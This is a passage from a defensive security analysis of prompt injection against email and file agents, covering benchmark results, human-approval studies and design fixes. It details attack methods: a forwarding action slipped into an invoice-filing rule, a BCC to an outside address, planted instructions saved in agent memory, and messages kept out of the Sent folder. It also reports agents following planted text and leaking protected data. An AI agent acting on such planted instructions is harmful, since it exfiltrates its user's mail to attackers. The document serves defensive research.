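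The Notion account explains the danger with three capabilities that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. A connected file store can provide all three, because it holds the user's files, other people can share documents into it, and the agent can share documents from it.

Criminals also use hidden instructions. Freestone (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that researchers at Google and Forcepoint had found them in web pages, documents and emails used in real attacks. This is strong evidence for the general method but provides little evidence about document properties or speaker notes in particular.

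Metadata would suit the method because text in a field that the agent reads but the user's program doesn't display is hidden like white text, without formatting tricks. Chang and colleagues built an email test case on this idea, assuming that the agent could read a message's body and metadata while the ordinary email program showed only the body. Document metadata works the same way only if the tool extracts it for the model. A comment in a Google Doc can reach Claude, but an author property has no effect if the tool leaves it out.

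An outsider with writer permission can later add such instructions to a document that the user has good reason to trust. *Conartist*, a 2026 study of attacks on agents that operate computers, includes a scenario in which an attacker modifies a file in a shared location and the victim's agent then reads it. Reader permission lets an outsider take what is in the file, but not change what the user's agent will read there.

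The effect is greatest when the agent opens the file without being asked. Some agents load a particular workspace file, such as CLAUDE.md, as background for every task. *Bad Memory* (2026) studies what happens when an attacker controls that file but not the model, the surrounding software or the user's request. The attacker's text could get there through an earlier injection, an ordinary security flaw, or a configuration the user copied from somebody else. Edit permission on the folder that holds the file would also let an attacker add the text, and the approver might have seen only a request to share a folder with Dana.

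## Forwarding rules and other settings that outlast one approval

A person who approves a forwarding rule also approves sending copies of future mail. An agent could add such a rule while tidying a mailbox, and the person might mistake it for routine filing.

### What a mail rule contains

A mail rule applies one or more actions to messages that meet its conditions. Gmail calls its rules filters. According to Google's *Manage Gmail filters*, a filter can select messages by sender, subject, size, attachment or any Gmail search, and a message must meet all the filter's conditions. The filter can forward the message, archive it, mark it as read or delete it. Gmail also has a separate auto-forwarding setting that sends all received mail to another address. The sample code in Google's *Managing Forwarding* turns this setting on and moves the forwarded messages to the trash, which would keep them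 out of the user's inbox.

Outlook's inbox rules work much the same way. The actions listed in Microsoft's *messageRuleActions resource type* include forwarding, redirecting, moving, marking as read and permanently deleting messages. A program that creates a rule must give it a name and an action, but conditions are optional, and a rule without conditions presumably applies to all incoming mail. Administrators can also forward all of a mailbox's mail or create transport rules, which act on mail across the organisation.

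Because one rule can have several actions, an attacker can add a harmful action to a rule the user wants. Suppose a user asks an agent to file invoices in their own folder, and a planted instruction makes the agent add a forwarding address:

| Part of the rule | Value | Did the user ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Invoices | Yes, with the wording left to the agent |
| Condition | The subject contains "invoice" | Yes |
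| First action | Move to the Invoices folder | Yes |
| Second action | Forward to attacker@outside.example | No |

If a user asks for a rule that moves invoices to the Invoices folder, an agent can create one that also forwards them. The forwarding is a task-preserving change, since the rule still does what the user asked, and it needs no extra tool call because it is part of the same rule. The summary "Move invoices to the Invoices folder" would be true but would omit the forwarding. The user can't rely on the rule's name either, since whoever creates the rule can call it anything.

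### Confirmation and blocking

Gmail normally sends a verification message to a new forwarding address and marks the address as pending. The address can't be used until its owner confirms it. Google exempts addresses in the same domain, a subdomain, or another domain that belongs to the same Workspace account.

This confirmation step protects strangers from unwanted mail, but it does little for the mailbox's owner, because an attacker who controls the destination address can confirm it. A limit on who can add forwarding addresses protects the owner better. According to Google's *Method* entry on creating forwarding addresses, only a service account with authority over the whole domain can add one through Gmail's programming interface. A service account belongs to a program, and an administrator has to grant it that authority. An ordinary mail tool that acts with one user's permission therefore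 can't register an attacker's address. It can create a filter that forwards mail, but only to an address that Gmail has already accepted.

An agent that uses a web browser instead of the programming interface could in principle open Gmail's settings page and add the address as a person would. The attacker could then confirm it.

Outlook's main obstacle comes after the forwarding rule is created. One call creates the rule, which is active at once in Microsoft's example, and Microsoft doesn't mention any confirmation by the destination in its instructions for the call. However, Exchange, the mail system behind Outlook at most organisations, now blocks automatic forwarding to outside addresses by default and returns a failure notice to the sender when it blocks a message. In a 2020 notice reproduced on the website Cloudscout, Microsoft said it made the change because attackers use automatic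 forwarding to take data out of organisations.

Administrators can turn outside forwarding back on. The policy also doesn't affect forwarding between colleagues, so an attacker who controls a colleague's mailbox could still receive the copies. Microsoft describes the policy as a control for organisations, but the call that creates a rule also works on personal accounts.

### Which agent tools can create rules

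An agent can create a rule through a mail connector only if the connector has a tool for it and the right permission. Google's and Microsoft's dedicated mail servers for agents have no such tool. Google's server has tools for searching, drafting and labelling, and requires permission to read mail and compose messages. Creating a filter requires a separate permission for mail settings, according to Google's *Method* entry on filters. Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* lists ten tools, all for handling individual messages.

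A labelling tool can still have a small lasting effect. Google's *MCP Reference* says that a label added to a conversation also applies to messages that join it later. The tool accepts trash and spam as labels, so a planted instruction might be able to hide a supervisor's future replies in one conversation.

Microsoft also offers a more general server. Its *Work IQ MCP tool reference (preview)* describes a tool that can create almost any kind of item in a user's Microsoft 365 account. The agent supplies the item's contents and a path, such as the one for calendar events. Inbox rules have a path of the same form, which Microsoft allows by default, so the agent can probably create them too. However, Microsoft doesn't mention inbox rules specifically, and each organisation's policy can block particular paths.

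Microsoft describes its design principle as "Fewer tools, more paths", so the same tool creates a draft, a meeting and perhaps a forwarding rule. This makes approval harder. If a host lets users save a permission for the whole tool, somebody who saves it while creating a meeting may also have permitted mail rules. The forwarding address would also be inside a block of encoded text, so an approver would have to read that text to find it.

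Independent developers have published servers that openly create mail rules. Glama's *create_filter* documents a Gmail tool from Shinzo Labs that takes an optional forwarding address. Glama also lists a Microsoft 365 server from Softeria that can create mail rules and a Google Workspace server that can create, list and delete filters. The *Gmail Manager* server has tools for filters and for the user's signature and vacation reply, which also affect later messages.

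| Tool | Can it create mail rules? | Can the rules forward mail? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gmail server | No | No |
| Microsoft's Work IQ Mail server | No | No |
| Microsoft's general Work IQ server | Probably, unless policy blocks it | Probably |
| Copilot in Outlook | Yes, after confirmation | Not documented |
| Shinzo Labs' Gmail server | Yes | Yes, to addresses Gmail has accepted |
| Softeria's Microsoft 365 server | Yes | Outlook rules can, but the tool's arguments may be narrower |
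| Gmail Manager | Yes | Yes, to addresses Gmail has accepted |

Copilot gained its rule-making feature in 2026, starting in April according to itelio. The feature could help an attacker even without forwarding, because a rule that deletes messages from a particular sender can hide a warning. Microsoft says that when a user changes an existing rule, Copilot shows both the current rule and the proposed update. An added action would be much easier to spot this way than if Copilot showed only the new version.

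### How attackers use rules in mailboxes they have taken over

Human attackers have used forwarding rules for years. MITRE's *Email Collection* (2020), an entry that the non-profit organisation MITRE last updated in October 2025 in its public catalogue of attackers' methods, names five groups that have done so:

| Group | What it did with rules |
|---|---|
| Kimsuky | Forwarded mail automatically from victims' accounts |
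| Silent Librarian | Forwarded mail automatically from compromised accounts |
| Star Blizzard | Monitored victims and kept access to their mail after password resets |
| LAPSUS$ | Sent all of an organisation's incoming and outgoing mail to a newly created account |
| Scattered Spider | Redirected messages that warned users of suspicious account activity |

Forwarding rules appeal to attackers such as Star Blizzard largely because they keep working after a password reset. An administrator who discovers a break-in will usually reset the victim's password, which locks the attacker out of the account. But the forwarding rule belongs to the mailbox, so the attacker still receives mail without signing in.

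The LAPSUS$ rule covered a whole organisation, so creating it required administrator privileges. An agent that acts for one employee shouldn't have those privileges, but one that helps an IT department might, and a single approval of a similar rule could then expose everyone's mail.

MITRE's list is good evidence that attackers value these rules, but little evidence of how often they use them, because MITRE doesn't count incidents. All five examples involve human groups, and the evidence on forwarding rules comes from accounts that people broke into. None of the agent attacks covered here created a mail rule. The closest evidence on agents comes from demonstrations and laboratory tests of their memory. A malicious rule created by an agent could also be hard to recognise, because if the user gave the agent permission, the mailbox's records may look as though the user made the rule.

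### One blind copy compared with one rule

A forwarding rule keeps exposing new messages, whereas a BCC exposes only the email it is on. If 40 incoming messages a week match the rule's condition, it exposes 40 × 52 = 2,080 messages in a year.

| Change | Chances to refuse | Messages exposed after one week | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCC on one email | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forwarding rule | 1 | 40 | 2,080 |
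| Instruction in the agent's memory to copy every invoice | Up to 1 for each copy, and perhaps 1 when the agent saves it | Up to 40 | Up to 2,080 |

The figures for the rule hold if the service delivers every copy and nobody removes the rule. The count for the memory instruction holds if the user has the agent handle all 40 invoices each week.

A forwarding rule runs without further tool calls, but an agent following a stored instruction must make a new tool call for each copy it sends. If the host asks for approval every time, the user has 40 chances a week to notice the address.

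Suppose a user notices an extra address on one approval screen in 20. A forwarding rule is approved only once, so the user has a 95 per cent chance of missing it. If the address instead appears on 40 screens in a week, the chance of missing it every time is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13 per cent. This assumes that each look is independent, which is probably too optimistic, because a user who has approved the same address several times may start to think of it as normal. A user who has switched off the prompts has no chance to notice either one at approval.

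A forwarding rule also exposes what other people send to the user, and can do so before the user has read it, whereas a BCC exposes a message the user has at least seen, because they wrote it or chose to send it.

### Instructions saved in an agent's memory

In the invoice attack that Chang and colleagues describe, the agent saves a rule that sends the attacker a copy of every invoice. The user may see nothing wrong with later invoices.

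Suppose the agent saves the rule in March. In April, an honest supplier sends an ordinary invoice, and the user asks the agent to forward it to the accounts department. The agent's software loads the stored rule into the context along with the user's request, and the agent drafts the email with the attacker in BCC. The April invoice contains no planted text, so scanning it finds nothing. To trace the address, an investigator has to look in the agent's memory and then work out which document it came from.

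Some defences restrict what an agent may do in response to text from untrusted sources. Such a defence might apply to the March invoice but not to the rule that came from it, because the agent's software may treat its own memory as trusted.

The memory attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot shows how little the user has to do. The attacker planted an instruction in an apparently ordinary document about Albert Einstein. After summarising the document, Copilot asked whether the information was helpful. Whether the user answered yes or no, Copilot stored the attacker's instruction. The reply acted as an approval, although the question gave no sign that anything would be saved. The stored instruction carried over into other conversations and influenced responses containing the user's secrets. Because the attack changed no recipients, it is better evidence that an instruction can last than that the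 invoice scenario would work.

Laboratory tests of this kind are uncommon. Chang and colleagues examined nine sets of prompt injection tests and found that attacks on an agent's stored state appeared mainly in sets built to test them. One of these, Trojan Hippo, resembles the invoice case. Its planted instructions stay inactive until the user makes a related request in a later session, then make the agent use a tool. Adding such attacks to an existing test usually means changing the simulated agent's environment, which may be why most tests leave them out. A good score on ordinary prompt injection tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist attacks on its memory.

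### What a later review can find

A mail rule can be detected for as long as it exists. In Exchange, administrators can list each mailbox's rules and the organisation-wide rules. Microsoft provides a report of users whose mail automatically goes to outside addresses. Users can ask Copilot to list their own inbox rules with their conditions and actions, which doesn't require approval because it changes nothing. In Gmail, users have to check both the auto-forwarding setting and the filters, since either can send mail out.

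An alert can find a forwarding rule sooner than a periodic check. The security software company Elastic has a detection rule, *M365 Exchange Inbox Forwarding Rule Created*, that searches Microsoft's audit records for new rules that forward, redirect or blind-copy mail outside the user's domain. If a rule forwards 40 messages a week, acting on an alert within a day limits the loss to about six messages, while a check every three months could allow about 500. The Elastic alert wouldn't catch a rule that forwards to a colleague's compromised account.

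MITRE warns that attackers can also hide a rule from Outlook and most Exchange administration tools by altering its properties. Finding the rule then takes a specialised editor that reads the mailbox's underlying data. An agent with a normal rule-making tool probably couldn't hide a rule this way.

An investigator needs both the agent's records and the mailbox's to find out whether an agent created a rule. *Work IQ Governance Reference*, a third-party guide to Microsoft's agent tools, lists audit records for each tool an agent runs. If the times of a tool call and a new rule match, the agent probably created the rule. Gmail Manager keeps its own log of every change and links the entries cryptographically, so an investigator can detect partial tampering.

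A single BCC can be harder to find afterwards than a forwarding rule, because the message may not be in the Sent folder. Microsoft's tool for sending mail has an optional argument that stops the message from being saved there, and a planted instruction could change that argument along with the recipients.

Removing a forwarding rule stops further copies but doesn't recover those already sent. The user has to delete a stored instruction from the agent's memory to stop it. If the product doesn't let users read that memory, the best remaining evidence may be the log of tool calls, where the same outside address would appear on one invoice after another.

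## How often agents make such changes and people notice them

A staged email reaches an attacker if the agent adds the attacker's address and the approver doesn't object. Researchers have measured these two steps separately and mostly with other kinds of change, so readers have to infer the rate for hidden BCC addresses from tests of altered payments, substituted recipients and actions nobody requested.

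### One changed argument in the next tool call

The closest measurement of agents is *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which tested whether models that ignore a planted instruction unrelated to the user's task also ignore one that stays close to it.

The researchers took the agent's correct next tool call and changed one important argument, such as an amount, a date, a recipient or the object of the action. Some attacks were instead meant to make the agent call a different tool on the same objects. In one banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50. One attack is meant to move the payment by a day, and another to raise it to 51.

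The tasks came from AgentDojo and from AgentDyn, a benchmark with shopping, everyday and software-hosting tasks. The researchers sorted their attacks into "incorrect" attacks, meant to cause an error such as the wrong date, and "harmful" attacks, meant to cause a loss, a disclosure or improper access. For comparison, they ran the benchmarks' own attacks, whose goals are unrelated to the task, such as changing the user's password.

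The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attacks succeeded, first on AgentDojo and then on AgentDyn.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect change | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 16.5 | 2.8 / 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5 / 1.0 | 10.9 / 16.8 | 4.1 / 4.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 16.4 / 35.3 | 8.3 / 11.8 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6 / 6.3 | 21.5 / 31.6 | 5.2 / 21.1 |
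| GLM-5.3 | 4.4 / 0.0 | 27.6 / 41.0 | 12.8 / 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9 / 1.0 | 32.2 / 43.4 | 8.3 / 10.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 / 2.1 | 32.4 / 32.0 | 5.7 / 14.7 |

Both kinds of task-related attack succeeded more often than the unrelated ones against every model. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only 2.3 per cent of the time, so someone who tested it with those alone might have thought it safe. Meta-SecAlign-70B did little better on incorrect changes, although its developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection.

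Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An unrelated attack counted as successful only if it changed the simulated environment as the attacker wanted, while most task-related attacks counted if the agent simply made the matching call. The models also ran with little or no reasoning and without any added defence, so a finished product could do better.

The harmful column is the better guide for a BCC address, because copying a stranger on a report discloses it. The single-attempt rates also fit this case better, because each of the three attempts sought a different change, while an attacker who wants one particular address in BCC has only one goal. For harmful changes, these rates ranged from 1.4 to 5.7 per cent on AgentDojo and from 2.0 to 12.6 per cent on AgentDyn. Gong and colleagues gave every model the same fixed instructions, so an attacker who reworded an instruction after each failure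 might succeed more often.

None of the benchmark's attacks added a BCC address or a new outside recipient. When an attack changed a recipient, the replacement always came from the user's request or from something the agent had already read.

### What a large set of tests can miss

Earlier tests of email agents were large but narrow. In the 2025 LLMail-Inject contest, members of the public produced 208,095 different attacks on an email assistant, and could adapt their attacks as they went. According to Chang and colleagues, all of these attacks belong to four scenarios, which determine the attacker's goal. The collection therefore shows many ways people try to cause the same few effects, but offers little evidence about other effects.

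Chang and colleagues checked nine benchmarks, including LLMail-Inject, against their nine dimensions. Each dimension has two categories, so there are 36 pairs of dimensions and 144 possible pairings of categories. Nineteen of these pairings, or 13 per cent, have no test in any of the nine benchmarks. Of the 36 pairings between less common categories, 15 have no test.

An added BCC address has at least three of these properties: it concerns the user's own task, changes only an argument, and leaves the task complete. A count of pairings can't show whether any benchmark tests all three together, so the gap for hidden recipients could be larger than the 13 per cent figure suggests.

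To see whether such gaps matter, the researchers took all 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and picked one attack at random for each. The model GPT-5.6-Luna completed every task and resisted every attack. The researchers then had another model rewrite the attacks so that each related to the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition, and aimed to change only arguments or text.

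Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5 per cent) succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 9 to 32 per cent. Even so, the model's perfect score on the original attacks did not mean that it would resist related ones.

Defences varied in how much they helped:

| Configuration | Rewritten attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed during the attacks |
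|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 7 of 40 | Not stated |
| MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task | 8 of 40 | Not stated |
| DeBERTa, a small model that detects injections | 3 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injections | 3 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Seven of the 40 attacks also succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was tested as a separate model. MELON probably did poorly because an attack that waits for a condition can stay inactive when MELON runs the agent without the user's real task, so comparing that run with the normal one doesn't reveal the attack. CaMeL stopped all but one attack, but the agent finished barely a quarter of its work, which few users of an email assistant would accept.

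The rewriting added three properties at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from attacking arguments. The researchers also didn't require the rewritten attacks to preserve the user's task, so some of the seven successes may have produced wrong results that a user would quickly notice, unlike a BCC address.

### Additions to work already under way

AgentDojo tasks are short, whereas people may work with an assistant for hours. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested agents in longer sessions, mostly using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. The benchmark has 120 scenarios set in software, finance, healthcare, law and computer operations.

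In each scenario, the agent first did 45 turns of ordinary work. It then encountered the planted content in a skill (a file of working instructions), an email from an apparent colleague, or a web page. In the rest of the 64-turn conversation, the user asked for summaries, email drafts and checklists, which gave the agent repeated chances to include something it shouldn't. The researchers ran each scenario three times and counted the majority result.

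Attacks succeeded in 40 per cent of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the five models, and in 75 per cent with GPT-5.1, the least resistant. These rates are much higher than those Gong and colleagues reported, but the difference doesn't measure progress, because these models are older and were tested with attacks that the researchers had repeatedly refined against leading models.

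The results by type of harm are more useful here:

| Effect | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Puts protected data in a document or draft | 65% | 93% |
| Accepts a fraudulent recipient, account or other destination | 30–35% | 55–70% |
| Sends credentials to an unauthorised address or outside service | 0% | 60–63% |

The range of 55 to 70 per cent for fraudulent destinations covers the four models other than Sonnet. Sonnet's zero for credentials is encouraging, but it is based on only about 15 scenarios. A model with a true failure rate of 18 per cent would have no failures in 15 scenarios about one time in 20.

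While developing the email attacks, Wei and colleagues found that an attack worked far more often if it added something to a document the agent was already writing. Attacks that requested a new action, such as forwarding a file to a personal account, tended to fail. Wei and colleagues don't give rates for this comparison, so it is better treated as an observation from building the benchmark than as a measured result.

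They also report that agents always rejected unknown email addresses, but this finding concerns senders. It comes from a comparison of how far agents trusted messages from managers, executives, automated systems and strangers. An agent that ignores a stranger's email might still add a stranger's address to a BCC field if the instruction seems to come from a colleague.

In eight scenarios, Sonnet disclosed all 40 planted protected items when the senders' names matched colleagues named in the workspace, and 19 when the workspace gave only job titles. The agent seems to have treated a matching name as evidence of who was writing.

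Agents were better at catching changed payment details because they could compare them with other files. They rejected a new account number when only one source supported it and accepted it when several did. A BCC address may be harder to catch this way. An invoice or contract may contain the right account number, but a BCC field is normally empty, and few workplaces keep a record of who should not be copied.

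Success rates were also higher in longer sessions. In eight finance scenarios, the rate against Sonnet rose from 50 per cent in 10-turn conversations to 77.5 per cent in 64-turn ones, and the rate against GPT-5.1 rose from 75 to 95 per cent. Sonnet's overall rate also varied with the surrounding software, from 40 per cent in OpenClaw to 48.6 per cent in Nanobot, another agent framework. A rate measured for a model in one short test may therefore be lower than the rate for a product built on the same model.

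### What the agent experiments imply for an added BCC address

All three experiments suggest that agents are more likely to follow a planted instruction when it fits the work they are doing. Adding a BCC address fits well because the agent only has to fill in one more value in a tool call it was already going to make.

The address itself fits less well, because its owner has no part in the task. Gong and colleagues used only recipients that the agent had already come across, which may have made their attacks easier to accept. Some of the unrelated attacks that models usually resisted did involve strangers, such as an attempt to invite an outside Gmail address to work on the user's code. But the results can't show whether the models were resisting the stranger or the unrelated request.

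The tests by Wei and colleagues are partial evidence that an unfamiliar recipient isn't enough to stop an agent. In those tests, a fraudulent destination replaced the correct one, which the agent could sometimes find elsewhere, whereas an added BCC address leaves the correct recipient in place.

Agents probably add a BCC address more often than they follow the unrelated instructions in standard benchmarks, but how much more often is unknown. Finding out would require keeping the task and the attacker's address the same, then comparing how often the agent adds the address in BCC, puts it in place of the real recipient, and sends it a second email. None of these three studies made that comparison.

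### How much the approval screen contains

In these experiments, nobody reviewed the agent's calls. Three other studies from 2026 tested how people supervise an agent, and one varied what the approval screen contained.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens and made decisions on 12 requests about email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set.

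The four screens gave increasing amounts of help. The first showed only a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third added the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
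|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

The second row is the most relevant to hidden recipients, because a screen must show at least every argument to reveal a BCC address the model wrote. People who saw the arguments approved 43 per cent of the unsafe requests. The improvement over the short description was 11.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about −1 to 24 points if all the decisions were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the same people made repeated decisions.

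Many of the unsafe requests were harder to judge than a BCC address. In the study's main example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the arguments alone don't reveal the problem.

A third of the unsafe requests were simpler violations that the reviewer could recognise from the proposed call itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. Adding a BCC address that the user never asked for is the same kind of violation. Hossain and colleagues break down the results only for the two fullest screens. People had the restriction and the offending argument in front of them but still approved 10 of 40 simple violations with the log and 7 of 40 with the consequence screen, or roughly one in five overall.

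The fourth screen's advantage over the third is also uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the fourth screen, but the interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

People who saw more information also refused slightly more legitimate requests. The extra refusals matter little in a 20-minute study, but they could add up for an office worker who might approve dozens of messages a day.

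### Approving actions that nobody requested

A person can read an accurate description of an action and still approve something they never asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Yan registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

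Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's private messages, went beyond them. No attacker was involved. Each request described the action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount.

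Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group first set rules for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or have the assistant ask.

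| How people gave permission | Participants | Excess actions approved when asked | Excess actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision for every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 59.6% |
| A model passes on doubtful actions | 44 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 53.9% |
| Participants set their own rules | 35 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 39.6% |

Letting people write their own rules didn't protect them better. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the excess actions they saw. The rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on everything. That difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the 14.5-point difference from the model-review group did not.

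The higher approval rate in the rules group is harder to interpret because those participants saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so the three groups weren't judging quite the same requests. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the results from the original sample were similar.

Participants in the model-review group saw 10 requests instead of 18 but approved a slightly larger share of the excess ones. This is evidence against the idea that people approve too much mainly because they see too many prompts. The evidence is weak, though, because the session took only about 11 minutes and hardly anyone would have tired of it.

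Approval rates varied widely by action. Among those who decided on everything, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 of 34 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Disclosure to outsiders seems to have made them more careful. If so, people may be fairly strict about a stranger's address once they notice it.

Participants often approved actions they had previously ruled out. Before the simulated day, they said whether an assistant should ever do certain things on its own. In the rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions they had said the assistant should never take.

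### People who were not looking for a problem

The participants in both approval studies knew that their job was to allow or refuse actions, but most people who use an agent are trying to get something else done. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people in that situation. They were recruited through a research platform and worked with compromised agents without knowing that the study was about security.

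Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip and answering email. The attacks were highly reliable, so the experiment measured the people rather than the agents. Afterwards, the researchers asked each person whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted "yes" or "unsure" as noticing.

When people received only a general warning at the start, the noticing rate was 8.6 per cent. This seems to be a share of tasks rather than people, because 47 of 549 tasks is 8.6 per cent and no whole number of the group's 183 people gives that figure. Across the study, people correctly described what had happened only 2.7 per cent of the time.

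A small reminder beside every response raised the rate of noticing to 20 per cent, and a dialog that interrupted the user when the agent's output was suspicious raised it to 25 per cent. These comparisons need some caution because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in their method but report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

Technical knowledge didn't help people notice problems. With the general warning, people with advanced computing expertise noticed a problem in 6.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 9.6 per cent for everyone else. The difference is only a few cases and could easily be chance, but the result gives no reason to expect IT staff to spot more hidden recipients than other staff. The researchers suggest that experts concentrated on the quality of the agent's work and took the way it worked for granted.

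People's confidence is also not a good sign of how well they are protected. About three quarters of the participants had said beforehand that they were confident they could recognise problems with AI. In Yan's study, people reported feeling in control under all three permission systems, including the one that blocked the least. Hossain and colleagues cite another study in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

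Participants in this study didn't decide whether to allow the harmful action, so the low rate isn't an approval rate. Many attacks also left them little to check, such as a biased ranking of candidates. In the email task, the agent sent a reply containing leaked information and then deleted it. An approval screen would have shown at least some of that reply before it was sent, so people would probably have caught the leak more often.

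### How far these results apply to a changed field

None of these studies measured how often people notice a changed BCC line, guest list or sharing permission. Hossain and colleagues included email, calendar and document requests but don't report results for individual fields. In Yan's study, the assistant sent messages and a calendar invitation. Each request named the recipient, but nobody had tampered with the recipients. All seven excess actions were separate, so a user could refuse them without losing anything they had asked for.

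A user who finds an unfamiliar address in BCC still wants the email to go out. If the screen offers only "allow" and "deny", refusing means asking the agent to start again, so a hurried user may assume that the address belongs there.

The studies also showed participants the relevant facts. Real approval screens may hide the BCC line behind a button or leave it out, and then reading the screen carefully will not reveal the extra recipient. People who saw the exact arguments approved 43 per cent of unsafe requests, so that figure could be too low for a product that hides them. It could also be too high for a well-designed screen, because most of the unsafe requests in that study were harder to recognise than an unexpected address.

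Results would probably differ by field. An added guest or a wider sharing permission is probably harder to spot than an address in a BCC line that is usually empty, but none of these studies tested this comparison.

Attacks are also much rarer in ordinary use than in experiments. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, so people had good reason to be suspicious. When the screen showed the exact arguments, they refused 57 per cent of unsafe requests and 10 per cent of legitimate ones. If people behaved the same way when only one request in 1,000 was unsafe, they would refuse about 100 legitimate requests for every 1,000 they saw and have a 57 per cent chance of stopping the unsafe one. Users who find that nearly all their refusals were mistakes will probably refuse fewer requests, including unsafe ones.

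The agent's failure to reject a change and the person's failure to notice it are probably related. The agent is most easily misled by a change that fits the task, and the same fit makes the change look normal to the approver. If the two failures were unrelated, an agent that adds the address in 5 per cent of attempts and a person who approves it 43 per cent of the time would let about 2 per cent of attempts succeed. The true figure for changes of this kind could be well above that, and an attacker who can send a hundred emails doesn't need a high success rate.

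## Ways to show, limit and lock the fields

Agents and approvers probably miss many of the same plausible changes, so approval also needs measures that depend less on either of them. A host can draw the approval screen from the tool call itself. Software outside the model can limit the values a call may contain. A binding can prevent changes after approval, and the mail or file service can check what it is about to deliver.

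### Drawing the screen from the call

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested a case almost identical to the supervisor example. A user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address. The researchers prepared two approval screens. One showed the agent's description, which was accurate except that it left out the blind copy. Trusted software generated the other from the tool call, with both addresses in the title and a line warning that there were two recipients.

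Fifteen current language models then acted as approvers. All of them approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the screen generated from the call. This is strong evidence that the description hid the problem and the call revealed it. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many people would notice the problem.

To draw such a screen, the host pauses the call before running it, puts its values in a standard form and lists every recipient, account, web address and file path. Software by Kodathala and colleagues also makes invisible characters visible, shortens long runs of blank space and warns the approver when a value is too long to show in full. These measures would help against tricks like the one in the Cursor demonstration, where the stolen text was off the edge of the screen. The software keeps the agent's explanation collapsed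 under a label marking it as untrusted.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software around a model, likewise puts the software's warning before the agent's words. It also discusses giving each request its own identifier, so that a user's answer can't approve a request they never saw.

The host also has to look up values that the call omits, such as a stored reply address or the contents of a saved draft. For the supervisor example, a full screen could look like this:

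| Field | Value | Where it came from | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| To | supervisor@company.example | Company directory | None |
| BCC | attacker@outside.example | Text in an old email | Outside the company, and not in your request |
| Reply-To | The user's own address | Account settings | None |
| Subject | Third-quarter report | Written by the agent | None |
| Body | The full two-line note | Written by the agent | None |
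| Attachment | Q3-report.pdf | Named in your request | None |

Each lookup needs an extra request and permission to read the setting. The setting could also change between the lookup and the sending.

#### Marking values the user never mentioned

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built the warning into a web browser that an agent controls. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the real recipient and amount from the form's fields, including hidden ones, and compares them with the user's typed instruction. An outside recipient whom the user never named triggers a prominent warning, with "Deny" as the default. If every value matches the request, the user can approve with a single tap.

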